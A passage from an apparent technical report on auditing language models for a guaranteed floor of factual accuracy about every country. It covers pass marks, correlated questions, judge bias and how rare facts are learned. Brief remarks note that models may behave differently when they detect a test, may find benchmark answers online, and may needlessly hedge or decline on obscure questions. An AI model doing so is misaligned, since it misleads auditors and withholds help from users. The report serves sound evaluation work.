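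An auditor should therefore run the questions twice, with search off and with search on, and save the pages the model retrieved in the second run. Results with search can change from week to week as pages and rankings change, even if the developer doesn't change the model. They also depend on the user's location and subscription plan, so a developer that reports only its best configuration may be describing a product that few people in Chad can use.

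## Writing the floor as a requirement and auditing it

Because the questions, the language and the search setting can decide whether a model passes, a guarantee needs those choices in writing before anyone runs the test, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test and reach the same verdict. The core of it fits on one line:

for every entity e in E and every domain d in D: Pr(correct | e, d, c) ≥ f

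Here E is the list of covered entities, D is a set of domains (subjects such as politics or public health), c is the conditions of use, and f is the floor. Pr is the probability that the model, under conditions c, correctly answers a question drawn at random from a stated collection of questions about entity e in domain d. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) write requirements of this kind in *Lumos* for other properties of language models, such as safety in long conversations. Nobody can test a model on every possible prompt, so they set a minimum probability of acceptable behaviour over a stated range of prompts and estimate the model's actual probability from a random sample.

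The words "for every" matter most, because an average can hide failures. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time about 180 countries and 40% of the time about the other 13. Its average over countries is 88.5%, which is above a floor of 80% even though the model falls far below that floor for 13 countries. Averaging over domains has the same effect. In NaijaFacts, weighting the three subjects equally would hide how few African statistics Claude Opus 5 knew. A floor is a worst-case statistic, which NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), testing guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends for assessing risk. It recommends mean accuracy for describing typical performance.

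### Filling in the blanks

Each domain needs a written definition and a register of its question sources. Broad domains bring back the problem with averages. In a domain called "society", for example, correct answers to easy questions about presidents would offset wrong answers to hard ones about child mortality. Very narrow domains run out of questions. Each added domain also makes the guarantee stricter, because every covered entity must pass one more test.

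The test conditions include the language, whether search is on, and whether the model thinks before answering. The floor should apply to each setting separately, which for Nigeria could mean five tests for the languages alone. A developer could reasonably promise one floor for the model answering from memory and a higher one for the product with search on, as long as it reports the two results separately rather than only the better one.

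A guarantee about "the model" should also name the version, the provider and the settings. According to NAAIMES, two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the parameters at lower precision to save computing power. Auditors should test at the default sampling temperature if that is what users get. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier scores because doing so can also change accuracy. In one of his made-up examples, setting the temperature to zero raises a model's expected score from 67% to 75%.

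A floor on correct answers alone rewards guessing instead of declining to answer. Adding a ceiling on wrong answers would fix this. With a floor of 80% right and a ceiling of 10% wrong, a model that knows exactly 80% of the answers has to decline at least half of the remaining questions.

The floor can be absolute, such as 80%, or relative, such as four fifths of the model's score for the United States. The choice matters a great deal for official statistics. In NaijaFacts, the strongest models scored below 80% even for the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than half as high for Nigeria. These models would miss an absolute floor of 80% for all three countries, which would obscure how much worse they do on Nigeria, whereas the relative floor would single out Nigeria. But a developer could meet a relative floor by making the model worse on American questions, and an auditor would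 have to estimate two uncertain scores for each comparison. Absolute floors that differ by domain seem the better choice. Whoever sets them can base them on current models' scores for well-documented entities, so that the floor for statistics doesn't start out higher than any model can reach.

The last blank is the consequence of failure, without which the floor is only a target. A developer might have to publish the failure, warn users who ask about the entity, repair the fault by a deadline, or keep the new version off the market. The milder measures can follow quickly from weak evidence, while a penalty calls for stronger proof. With everything filled in, a guarantee might read as follows:

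*For each member state of the United Nations, and separately for politics and for public health, version 3.1 answers at least 80% of questions drawn from the 2026 register correctly and at most 10% wrongly. This holds in English and in the country's most widely spoken language, at default settings, with search off. The developer publishes any failure within 30 days and repairs it within six months.*

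### An illustrative audit of 193 countries

Suppose an auditor tests the 193 UN member states in one domain and one language, with a floor of 80% and 120 questions per country. Nobody has run this audit, and the numbers are only illustrative. A score of 97 out of 120 is above 80%, but a model with a true accuracy of 78% would score at least that well about one time in four. The auditor therefore needs a pass mark high enough that a model below the floor is unlikely to pass by luck.

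The exact binomial method, or Clopper-Pearson method, supplies one. For k correct answers to n questions, the lower bound at 95% confidence is the accuracy p that solves

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05, summing from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. The left-hand side is the chance that a model with true accuracy p gets k or more questions right. Any accuracy below the bound would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. With 104 correct answers out of 120, or 86.7%, the bound is just above 80%, and with 103 it is just below. Equivalently, a model whose true accuracy for a country is exactly 80% has about a 4% chance of scoring 104 or more and a 6.5% chance of scoring 103 or more. The pass mark is therefore 104.

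The more familiar method, which subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the score, would set the pass mark at 103 and let through slightly too many failures. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method somewhat too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, a different approximation, or a simple Bayesian one. Here the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval also gives a pass mark of 104.

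This pass mark protects users against a false certificate, but it also fails many models that are good enough. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% for every country, well above the floor. Each country then has a 91.0% chance of passing, so about 17 of the 193 would fail on average. The chance that all of them pass is 0.910 to the power of 193, or about 1.3 in 100 million, so the developer would almost certainly be unable to prove that the model meets the floor for every country.

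Asking more questions per country solves the problem. For the developer to have a 90% chance that all 193 countries pass, each country has to pass with a probability of about 99.95%. The smallest test that achieves this has 293 questions per country and a pass mark of 246, which gives a 91.3% chance that all of them pass. With 288 questions, the chance is 89.4%. The larger test requires 56,549 questions instead of 23,160 for each combination of domain and language.

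Improving the model helps more than lengthening the test. If true accuracy were 95% for every country, there would be a 98% chance that all countries pass with the original 120 questions per country. A developer that expects an audit therefore has good reason to aim well above the floor. The auditor can also save effort by asking 120 questions about every country and then asking new questions only where the first result is unclear. That gives a country below the floor two chances to pass by luck, so the auditor has to plan both rounds in advance and divide the 5% risk between them.

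Most other entries are harder to audit than countries. The combined list proposed above has at least 10,000 entries, so asking 293 questions about each would take at least 2.9 million questions per domain, and a small town may not have 293 documented facts. For such entries, an auditor may be able to check only a weaker promise. If 62 entities drawn at random from the list all pass their tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the list meets the floor, even if each test has a 5% chance of passing an entity that should fail. This doesn't guarantee that any particular town meets the floor.

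### Certifying every country and accusing one

An auditor can certify that all 193 countries meet the floor by testing each one at a 5% error rate. Statisticians normally make each test stricter when they run many, because some errors are expected, but this certificate doesn't need that correction. The auditor issues it only if every country passes, so adding countries can only make it harder to get. The certificate is false only if at least one country is below the floor, and such a country has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of issuing a false certificate is also at most 5%.

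Auditors can easily be too strict when checking a rule against two limits. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) certifies rules for when a model should decline to answer, with a separate limit on each of two kinds of error. It divides a 10% risk of a mistaken conclusion equally between the two limits. This division is appropriate for publishing two bounds that hold together, but it isn't needed to decide whether one rule meets both limits. One rule for a small Qwen model made 1 error in 28 trials and failed because its upper bound was 16%, above the limit of 15%. Without the division, the bound would have been about 13%, and the rule would have met both limits.

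Accusations are different because each is a separate claim that could be wrong. If the auditor tests whether accuracy for each country is below 80%, again at 95% confidence, a score of 88 or less out of 120 counts as proof. A country with a true accuracy of exactly 80% scores that low 4.7% of the time. If all 193 countries were exactly at the floor, the auditor would on average wrongly report about nine of them as below it, and would almost certainly report at least one.

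The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the score that counts as proof to 79.

| Correct answers out of 120 | Verdict on an 80% floor |
|---|---|
| 104 or more | Meets the floor |
| 89 to 103 | Undecided |
| 80 to 88 | Below the floor, if the auditor tested only this country |
| 79 or fewer | Below the floor, even after a correction for 193 tests |

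The wide undecided band is a reason to write three outcomes into the guarantee: pass, fail and undecided. With only two, a score of 95 would fail if the developer had to prove that it meets the floor, but pass if a regulator had to prove a breach. An undecided result should normally lead to more test questions, not to a penalty or a certificate.

Holm's method is a little less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection. The auditor ranks the countries by the strength of the evidence against them and tests the first at 5% divided by 193, the next at 5% divided by 192, and so on, stopping at the first that doesn't meet its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of accusations that are false. That seems adequate for a developer's list of repairs, where a false alarm causes some unnecessary work, but too loose for fines. *evalci* (2026), a free software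 library for comparing models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison it runs, not just those a user wants to report.

Partial successes need the same care. Suppose 140 countries pass and the developer advertises all 140 by name. If 50 countries are really just below the floor, about two of them will have passed by luck and be on that list. The exemption doesn't cover the list, because it applies only to the single claim that every country passed, and the list amounts to 140 separate claims.

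### Questions that share a source

All these calculations assume that each question provides independent evidence. NaijaFacts departs badly from this assumption, because 81 of its 100 Nigerian items come from one survey report. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that a model which had memorised a single table could answer many of the items.

The usual way to measure the damage is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives it as

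DEFF = 1 + ρ × (n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of questions per source and ρ (rho) measures how closely results from the same source go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Dividing the number of questions by DEFF gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

When sources differ in size, n̄ has to be the average over questions of the size of the group each question belongs to. Suppose the 19 Nigerian items from outside the survey are independent. Then 81 questions belong to a group of 81 and 19 belong to groups of one, so n̄ is (81 × 81 + 19 × 1) / 100, or 65.8. Afolabi and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were only 0.1, DEFF would be 7.5 and the 100 items would be worth about 13 independent ones. A perfect score on 13 questions would not quite prove an accuracy of 80%, since a model at exactly 80% would get all 13 right 5.5% of the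 time. If ρ were 1, the average score would carry only as much information as one or two independent questions.

Real tests show effects of this size. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic's models on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found they were three times as large, which is equivalent to losing almost nine tenths of the questions. Asking the same question repeatedly reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but it doesn't replace the lost questions. In Miller's worked example, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which questions the test happens to include.

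The best remedy is for the auditor to draw 120 sources at random and then take one question from each, which mostly removes the problem. Where several questions have to share a source, the analysis should treat the source as the unit, so the 81 survey items count as a single group. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups for the standard correction, and Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected bell-curve intervals were unreliable on small tests.

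How much this matters depends on what the guarantee promises. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of questions that the set represents. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could prove a claim of 80% accuracy on 100 named questions much more easily, but that claim would matter little to Nigerians. The formula above refers to questions drawn from a larger collection, so it promises generalized accuracy.

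### Lumos as a certification tool

*Lumos* describes a programming language for certifying models against requirements like this one. The user represents a subject as a graph, with things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. The program picks part of the graph at random, inserts the names into a prompt template, sends the prompt to the model, and passes the answer to a judge, a separate program that returns right or wrong. After a set number of rounds, it calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a correct answer. To test a guarantee for Ghana, the graph could contain the country, its ministries and its cities, and each round might follow one random edge from Ghana and ask what lies at the other end. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works on closed models.

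Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test models that answer questions about images from a driving simulator. One task showed a clear road and asked whether a right turn was possible. Across 200 samples, Qwen2-VL was right 83% of the time in clear weather (interval 78% to 88%) and 6% of the time in heavy rain (interval 3% to 10%). A single test that mixed the two conditions equally would have given about 45%, which is far from the model's accuracy in either condition.

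The calculation is valid only if each round is independent and follows the same rules. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require a judge that keeps no memory between rounds and doesn't change during the test. A commercial chatbot that its provider updates without notice could break the second condition.

Lumos guarantees independent samples, but the facts it samples can still share a source. If 81% of the facts in a graph about Nigeria come from one survey, Lumos can sample them at random and produce a valid interval, but the certificate covers only what is in that graph. Someone still has to decide which facts belong in the graph and how often each should be sampled, which is most of the work for poorly documented entities. Chaudhary and colleagues found that a language model could write correct Lumos programs from plain descriptions, after up to three revisions of the descriptions, so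 the programming is unlikely to hold an auditor back.

### Errors in marking

With tens of thousands of answers to mark, auditors will probably use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes bias the score in a predictable way, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) expresses as

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

where θ (theta) is the true accuracy, p is the share of answers that the judge accepts, q₁ is the chance that it accepts a right answer, and q₀ is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. Suppose the true accuracy is 78%, and the judge accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. It will accept 0.78 × 0.98 + 0.22 × 0.20, or 80.8%. The model appears to be above the floor when it is really below. More questions make this worse, since a long enough test would pass the model almost every time.

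If the auditor knows q₁ and q₀, solving the equation for θ removes the bias:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, that is 0.608 / 0.78, which recovers the true 78%. To estimate the two rates, people have to mark a sample of the answers that the judge marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the final interval should include the uncertainty from that sample as well as from the test. A guarantee needs a separate sample for each language, because a judge that marks English well may accept too many wrong answers in Hausa.

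Using several judges can improve accuracy only slightly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small judge was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% of the time as a jury of five copies voting by majority, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. The stronger judges were less biased than the weaker ones but still changed some verdicts when the answers were reordered.

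Comparing a number with an official figure is easier than choosing the better of two answers, so these error rates probably overstate the problem for factual questions. Even so, NaijaFacts used Claude Opus 5 as its only judge while also testing that model, and left human marking and a second judge to later work. Most of its answers are numbers, which a fixed rule could mark more transparently. The rule would need a tolerance for rounding, which a guarantee should set before anyone sees the answers. NaijaFacts, for example, instructed its judge to accept 89% for 88.9%.

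### Disputed and missing answers

Official surveys and international databases can give different figures for the same country and year. Afolabi and colleagues therefore chose one source for each statistic and used it for all 54 African countries. This makes countries comparable, but a model may still lose marks because of the answer key if it gives a figure from another reputable source. A fairer key would accept any figure from a published list of official sources, and each question would state the year.

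They also dropped items whose figure was missing or ambiguous when their program fetched it. This is sensible for a benchmark but risky for a guarantee, because the countries with the weakest statistical offices would have the fewest questions. The auditor should publish the number of dropped items for each country and replace them using other sources.

Answers that nobody can confirm can decide the result of an audit. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models extract facts from documents and compared the facts with an answer key. They couldn't check 13% of the facts from Claude Sonnet 5, and 53% of the rest were right. Counting the unchecked facts as wrong lowered the figure to 46%, and counting them as right raised it to 59%. In the illustrative audit, a country with 100 right answers, 14 wrong ones and 6 that nobody can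 settle could score anywhere from 100 to 106, which is on both sides of the pass mark. The result is therefore undecided unless the guarantee already has a rule for such answers.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

A developer that knows the audit questions can train its model on the answers. Suppose a register contains 2,000 facts about a country's public health, and the auditor always tests the same 120. If the model knows 60% of the register and 60% of the tested facts, training it on the 48 answers it lacks would raise its audit score to 100%, but its knowledge of the whole register to only 62.4%.

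A developer that trained its model on all 2,000 facts would be complying, not cheating, because a guarantee exists to get developers to teach their models more about neglected places. The register can therefore be public as long as the sample is secret, and each audit should draw a new sample. This is fairly easy for statistics. Afolabi and colleagues fetched their figures for 54 countries automatically from international databases, and the same program could produce new questions for every audit. The wording should vary too, or a model may learn the template and still fail when a user asks in ordinary language.

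An auditor who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service sends every question to the developer's computers, so a hidden test is reliably hidden only once. To avoid this, the developer can submit the model to be tested elsewhere. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme that works this way. Outside groups supply unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment as a neutral third party. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them covers facts about countries yet, but the programme could accept such a test if someone supplied the data.

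When a test runs in a closed environment, the model that a developer submits may not be the one the public uses. A developer could also recognise an auditor's account and send its questions to a larger model, or allow more time for thinking. Repeating a small part of the test through ordinary paid and free accounts would help expose these differences. NAAIMES also warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, even if they don't mention it. Signs of an audit can't make a model produce a fact it never learned, but they might make it guess less or think longer. The best protection is to use questions that look like those of real users.

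Search is another way for test answers to leak to the model. NAAIMES reports cases of models finding benchmark answers online and recommends switching off internet access where it isn't essential. A test of the product with search on needs that access, so the auditor has to check the saved pages for copies of the test and discard any question whose answer came from one.

Auditors can also bias the result unintentionally by adjusting prompts until the model does well. NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and advises keeping a separate set of questions for the final score. If the floor is meant to describe what ordinary users get, auditors arguably shouldn't tune the prompts at all.

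### Repeating the audit

A certificate applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions. New weights can change what the model knows, and a new hidden instruction from the developer can make it refuse more often. A new search provider or a cheaper way of running the model could also push a country below the floor. The guarantee should define each of these changes as an update. Facts also go out of date when countries hold elections and publish new surveys, so the certificate should expire after a fixed period even if the developer changes nothing.

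A full audit after every small update would be expensive. An auditor can check whether one is necessary with a shorter comparison that puts the same questions to the old and new versions and measures the difference on each question. Miller shows that this pairing makes the comparison more precise when both versions tend to do badly on the same questions. In his example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance. Two versions of one model would probably have a higher correlation. The comparison can detect a decline, but it can't renew the certificate, because a model could stay exactly the same and still be below the floor.

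The terms also have to limit retries. A model that is safely above the floor for 192 countries and at or just below 80% for the last one has about a 4% chance of passing one audit. If the developer can submit it ten times and publish the best result, the chance rises to about a third. The auditor should register each attempt before it starts and publish the result whatever it is. After a failure, the developer should have to show what it changed before trying again.

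## Raising entities that fall below the floor

The right fix after a failed audit depends on why the model got the answers wrong. The fact may have been missing from the training text, or too rare in it for the model to learn. The model may have learned the fact but fail to produce it when asked. Or the fact may be unsuited to training, such as a figure that a statistical office published last week, so the model has to look it up. A fix aimed at the wrong cause can be expensive and have little effect. For instance, adding more training text about Chad may do little for a model that has already learned the facts but can't recall them.

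### Finding the cause

A developer can search its own training text, which an outside auditor normally can't. For each question the model fails, the developer can count the passages that contain both the entity and the answer, as *LMEnt* (2025) does to trace when models learn facts. The count has to include former names, or the developer may conclude that facts about Eswatini are missing when they appear under Swaziland. If the fact appears, the encoding test that Calderon and colleagues used can show whether the model has learned it. The table matches each cause to its sign and its remedies.

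| Cause | Sign | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the training text | No passage contains both the entity and the answer | Add text, or look the fact up |
| Too rare to learn | Passages exist, but the model can't complete them | State the fact more often, or use a larger model |
| Learned but not recalled | The model completes the passage but fails the question | Train on questions and answers, or let the model think |
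| Available only by lookup | The fact is newer than the training text, or changes often | Retrieval |

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, points to two places at the end of the process where a model can also lose a fact. Training a model to be helpful and safe can teach it to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. Many systems also discard the least likely next tokens before choosing one, which can remove the right answer about a rare entity. The developer can check for both easily by putting the failed questions to the model as it was before the helpfulness and safety training, and again without discarding any tokens.

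### Threshold frequency

The best account of why a model may never learn a rare fact comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies, each giving a person's name and five random facts: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They trained models on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right answer.

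Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on 1.28 million biographies. It scored close to zero when the biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training text, and 80% when they made up 40%. At a 20% share, they trained the model for four times as long, so that each biography appeared about 200 times, and it still scored close to zero. A 70-million-parameter model failed on a set of 320,000 biographies even after each one had appeared about 3,000 times. Evidently the number of repetitions matters less than how often a biography appears relative to the rest of the training text.

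Gu and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that a model can store only a limited amount of information. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Anything the model stores about the biographies takes up room it could have used for web text. They treat a well-trained model as one that uses its capacity to lower the total loss as much as possible.

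Let r be the share of biographies in the training text, and let p be the probability that an item drawn from the biographies calls for one particular fact. Storing one more bit of information about that fact lowers the average loss by

r × p

This gain stays the same however many facts the model has already stored, because the facts are random and one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's.

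Web text is full of patterns, some much more useful than others, so the gain from extra capacity shrinks as the model learns the useful ones. The loss on web text typically falls with capacity M as C + A × M^(−a). Here C is the part of the loss that no model can remove, A is a constant, and a is the exponent that sets how fast the loss falls with size. The gain from one more bit is the slope of this curve times the share of web text:

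(1 − r) × a × A × M^(−(a + 1))

Storing the biographies pays only if r × p is larger than this. When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1 and drops out. The fact's frequency in the whole training text, f = r × p, then has to exceed a threshold that depends on the size of the model:

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(a + 1)

A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. Accuracy rises suddenly because all the biographies appear equally often and cross the threshold together.

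To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies, which together made up 1% of the training text, into 100 groups of steeply declining frequency. For each model size, they found the first group on which accuracy dropped below 80%. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory had predicted 1.283, because a was about 0.283 for the web text they used. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger needs a biography to appear about one fourteenth as often, and a model half the size needs it to appear 2.2 times as often.

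### How far the threshold applies to real entities

Random biographies are artificial, and Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes in text that mixes simple facts with complex ones. They also tested existing models on about 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views in place of training frequency. Larger models could again answer questions about less popular entities. But when they fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. A developer can't use such a loose relation to predict which entities its own model will miss, particularly since page views correlate poorly with training frequency among obscure entities.

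*LMEnt* gives a further reason not to treat the threshold as a strict cutoff. It reports that between two training checkpoints, a model learned roughly 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times.

Independent work supports the broader claim that small models fail on rare material that larger ones learn from the same text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted new tasks into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex tasks. In smaller experiments, they withheld a rare task for a while and then reintroduced it. Narrow models learned some of the task each time but lost it as training on common tasks resumed, while wide models kept most of it and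 built on it. This suggests that small models respond to rare facts but keep overwriting them. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a similar pattern for comparing two entities. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to do this from ordinary text, while one with 13 billion learned after about a trillion tokens and one with 32 billion after 400 billion tokens.

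### Restating facts compactly

If a fact is too rare, the obvious remedy is to state it more often, and short statements do this with the least added text. Gu and colleagues tested this by continuing to train a 410-million-parameter model. The opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people, along with ten paraphrases of each, made up 10% of the training text. They then added lines giving only a person's name, birth date and occupation. When the lines came to 10% of the length of the original biographies, birth dates appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many of them. At 30%, they appeared about three times as often and the model learned twenty times as many. The extra lines hardly affected the model's general ability. It averaged 55.8% on five general tests, compared with 56.0% after training on the biographies without the lines and 57.6% before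 any of this training.

The model probably learned the facts outside the added lines slightly less well. Gu and colleagues held the total share of biographical text constant, so at 30% everything else in the biographies appeared about 23% less often, and they tested only birth dates. A developer using this method therefore has to decide which facts to add. A floor with a public register of facts makes that decision easier. The method seems particularly suitable for the Nigerian survey figures, which a developer could convert from tables in a PDF report into tens of thousands of short lines.

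Labelling sources may also help. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that adding a domain name such as wikipedia.org to the start of training documents significantly increased how much knowledge a model stored, because models can learn which domains are rich in facts. A developer could label the publications of national statistical offices in the same way.

A little more training, which Zhou and colleagues used for their 20 countries, may not be enough to repair a finished model. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that entities that had been rare in the original training gained little from further training, and that the models never acquired several of them. In one long run, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's factual recall peaked after three to five passes through the new documents and then collapsed, while its loss on the text kept falling before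 it levelled off. A developer watching only the loss would have thought the repair was going well. Gu and colleagues had better results from continued training, perhaps because nine tenths of their mixture was general text. Whatever the mixture, developers should test factual recall at regular points during the repair.

### How a longer list can fail everyone

Gu and colleagues' other remedy is to discard some of the biographies at random. Because biographies keep a fixed share of the training text, each remaining one appears more often. The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter model with biographies at 20% of the text. Accuracy is over all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers discarded.

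| Biographies kept | Share of the original set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 25% | 23.5% |
| 640,000 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 720,000 | 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 800,000 | 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,280,000 | 100% | 0.4% |

Guessing would score 0.4%. Adding 80,000 people to a list of 720,000 therefore cost nearly everyone on it.

These results agree well with the earlier runs on where the threshold lies. Each biography, about 100 tokens long, appeared at least once every 360 million tokens of training text in this model's successful runs, and at most once every 400 million in its failed runs. If the exponent of 1.152 also held for a model a hundred times larger, with 41 billion parameters, the threshold would be roughly once every 75 billion tokens, or about 130 times in 10 trillion. This extrapolates well beyond the model sizes on which Gu and colleagues measured the exponent, but it would help to explain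 why the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' tests had encoded nearly all the facts from Wikipedia.

For a guarantee, the important variable is the length of the list. If S facts share a fraction r of the training text equally, each has a frequency of r / S. The share needed to get them over the threshold is then

r_threshold ∝ S / M^(a + 1)

Suppose a developer reserves a fixed share of its training text for covered entities and gives each the same number of facts. Extending the list from 193 countries to 10,000 entities cuts each fact's frequency to about 1/52 of its original level. The model would need to be about 31 times larger to keep the facts above the threshold. Covering the roughly 6 million entities with an article in the English Wikipedia would require a model about 7,900 times the original size. A developer that lengthens its list without enlarging the model or the reserved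 share could push every entity below the floor.

The entities wouldn't all fall below the floor at the same time, because the list isn't their only source of text. India would still appear constantly in ordinary web pages, while Tuvalu depends much more on the added text. If the list became too long, the entities it was mainly meant to protect would therefore fall below the floor first. Enlarging the reserved share is possible but can lower the model's general performance. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies from zero to 30%, the model's average score on general tests dropped by 2.1 points, and it still learned almost none of the 1.28 million people.

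A developer can't meet the floor by discarding text about covered entities at random, because a model that knows half the countries very well and the rest not at all fails it. The developer can instead discard text about entities outside the list, or include fewer facts about each entity. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) used the training loss to select data, limiting the number of facts and evening out how often they appear. A model with 110 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text selected this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a model ten times its size trained on the full dataset. Evening out the frequencies is close to what a floor requires, but the method doesn't favour the entities on any particular list.

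### Storage compared with frequency

Lack of storage capacity is very unlikely to explain why a model misses the small countries on a short list. *Physics of Language Models* trained models on controlled sets of facts and estimated that they can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, so 20 bits are enough to pick one answer out of about a million.

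The table applies the lower estimate to lists of different lengths, assuming 1,000 facts per entity and 20 bits per fact. The last column assumes that only a hundredth of that capacity is available. This allows for an argument in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) that the memory available for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge crowds them out.

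| Entities covered | Information to store | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters if 1% of capacity is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 countries | 3.9 million bits | 1.9 million | 193 million |
| 10,000 listed entities | 200 million bits | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 6 million Wikipedia entities | 120 billion bits | 60 billion | 6 trillion |

Even on the pessimistic assumption, the facts about 193 countries would take up less than 0.3% of a model with 70 billion parameters, but storage becomes a limit for 6 million entities. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total a model memorises stays constant as the data grows, so it memorises less of each item. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would require about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

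The failed runs of Gu and colleagues show this more directly. Their 410-million-parameter model had ample room for the biographies but stored almost none of them, because it could lower its loss more by using that room for web text. The five facts in each biography contain about 46 bits, given the number of dates, cities, universities, subjects and employers that the researchers drew from. All 1.28 million biographies come to about 58 million bits, which at 2 bits per parameter would fill 29 million parameters, or 7% of the model.

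### Improving recall

If the model completes the passage but fails the question, more text of the same kind may not help much. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding questions and answers to the training text, or teaching the model in later training to make better use of what it has stored. Across 104 statistical tests, they found no significant difference between questions worded like the source and questions in natural wording. But most models did worse on reverse questions, so a developer restating facts about Chad should probably write them both ways, with one line from the country to its capital and another from the capital to the country.

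Thinking is the easiest remedy to apply because it requires no new training. In the strongest models, 10–20% of the facts were available only with thinking on. Calderon and colleagues checked whether thinking helped only by making answers more varied, which would give the models more chances to be right. Models designed to think became more consistently correct, which counts against that explanation. But thinking makes every answer slower and more expensive, and a model can't always detect when it is needed. If a floor applies at default settings, a developer could switch thinking on automatically for questions about covered entities. It would have to include free accounts, or the guarantee would hold only for subscribers.

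### Larger models and the case for lookup

A developer could also wait for its next, larger model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimate what that would achieve. They had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for whether they were genuine and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores fitted

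quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On this curve, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches a score of 0.5 only for topics with about 220,000 works, and a model with 405 billion parameters for topics with about 800. The formula explains 60% of the variance, so individual models can differ a good deal from it.

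Larger models do better, but very rare topics would require enormous ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give a figure nearer 33 trillion, still 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers expect extra training text to help most with topics just below the threshold, and recommend retrieval for those far below it.

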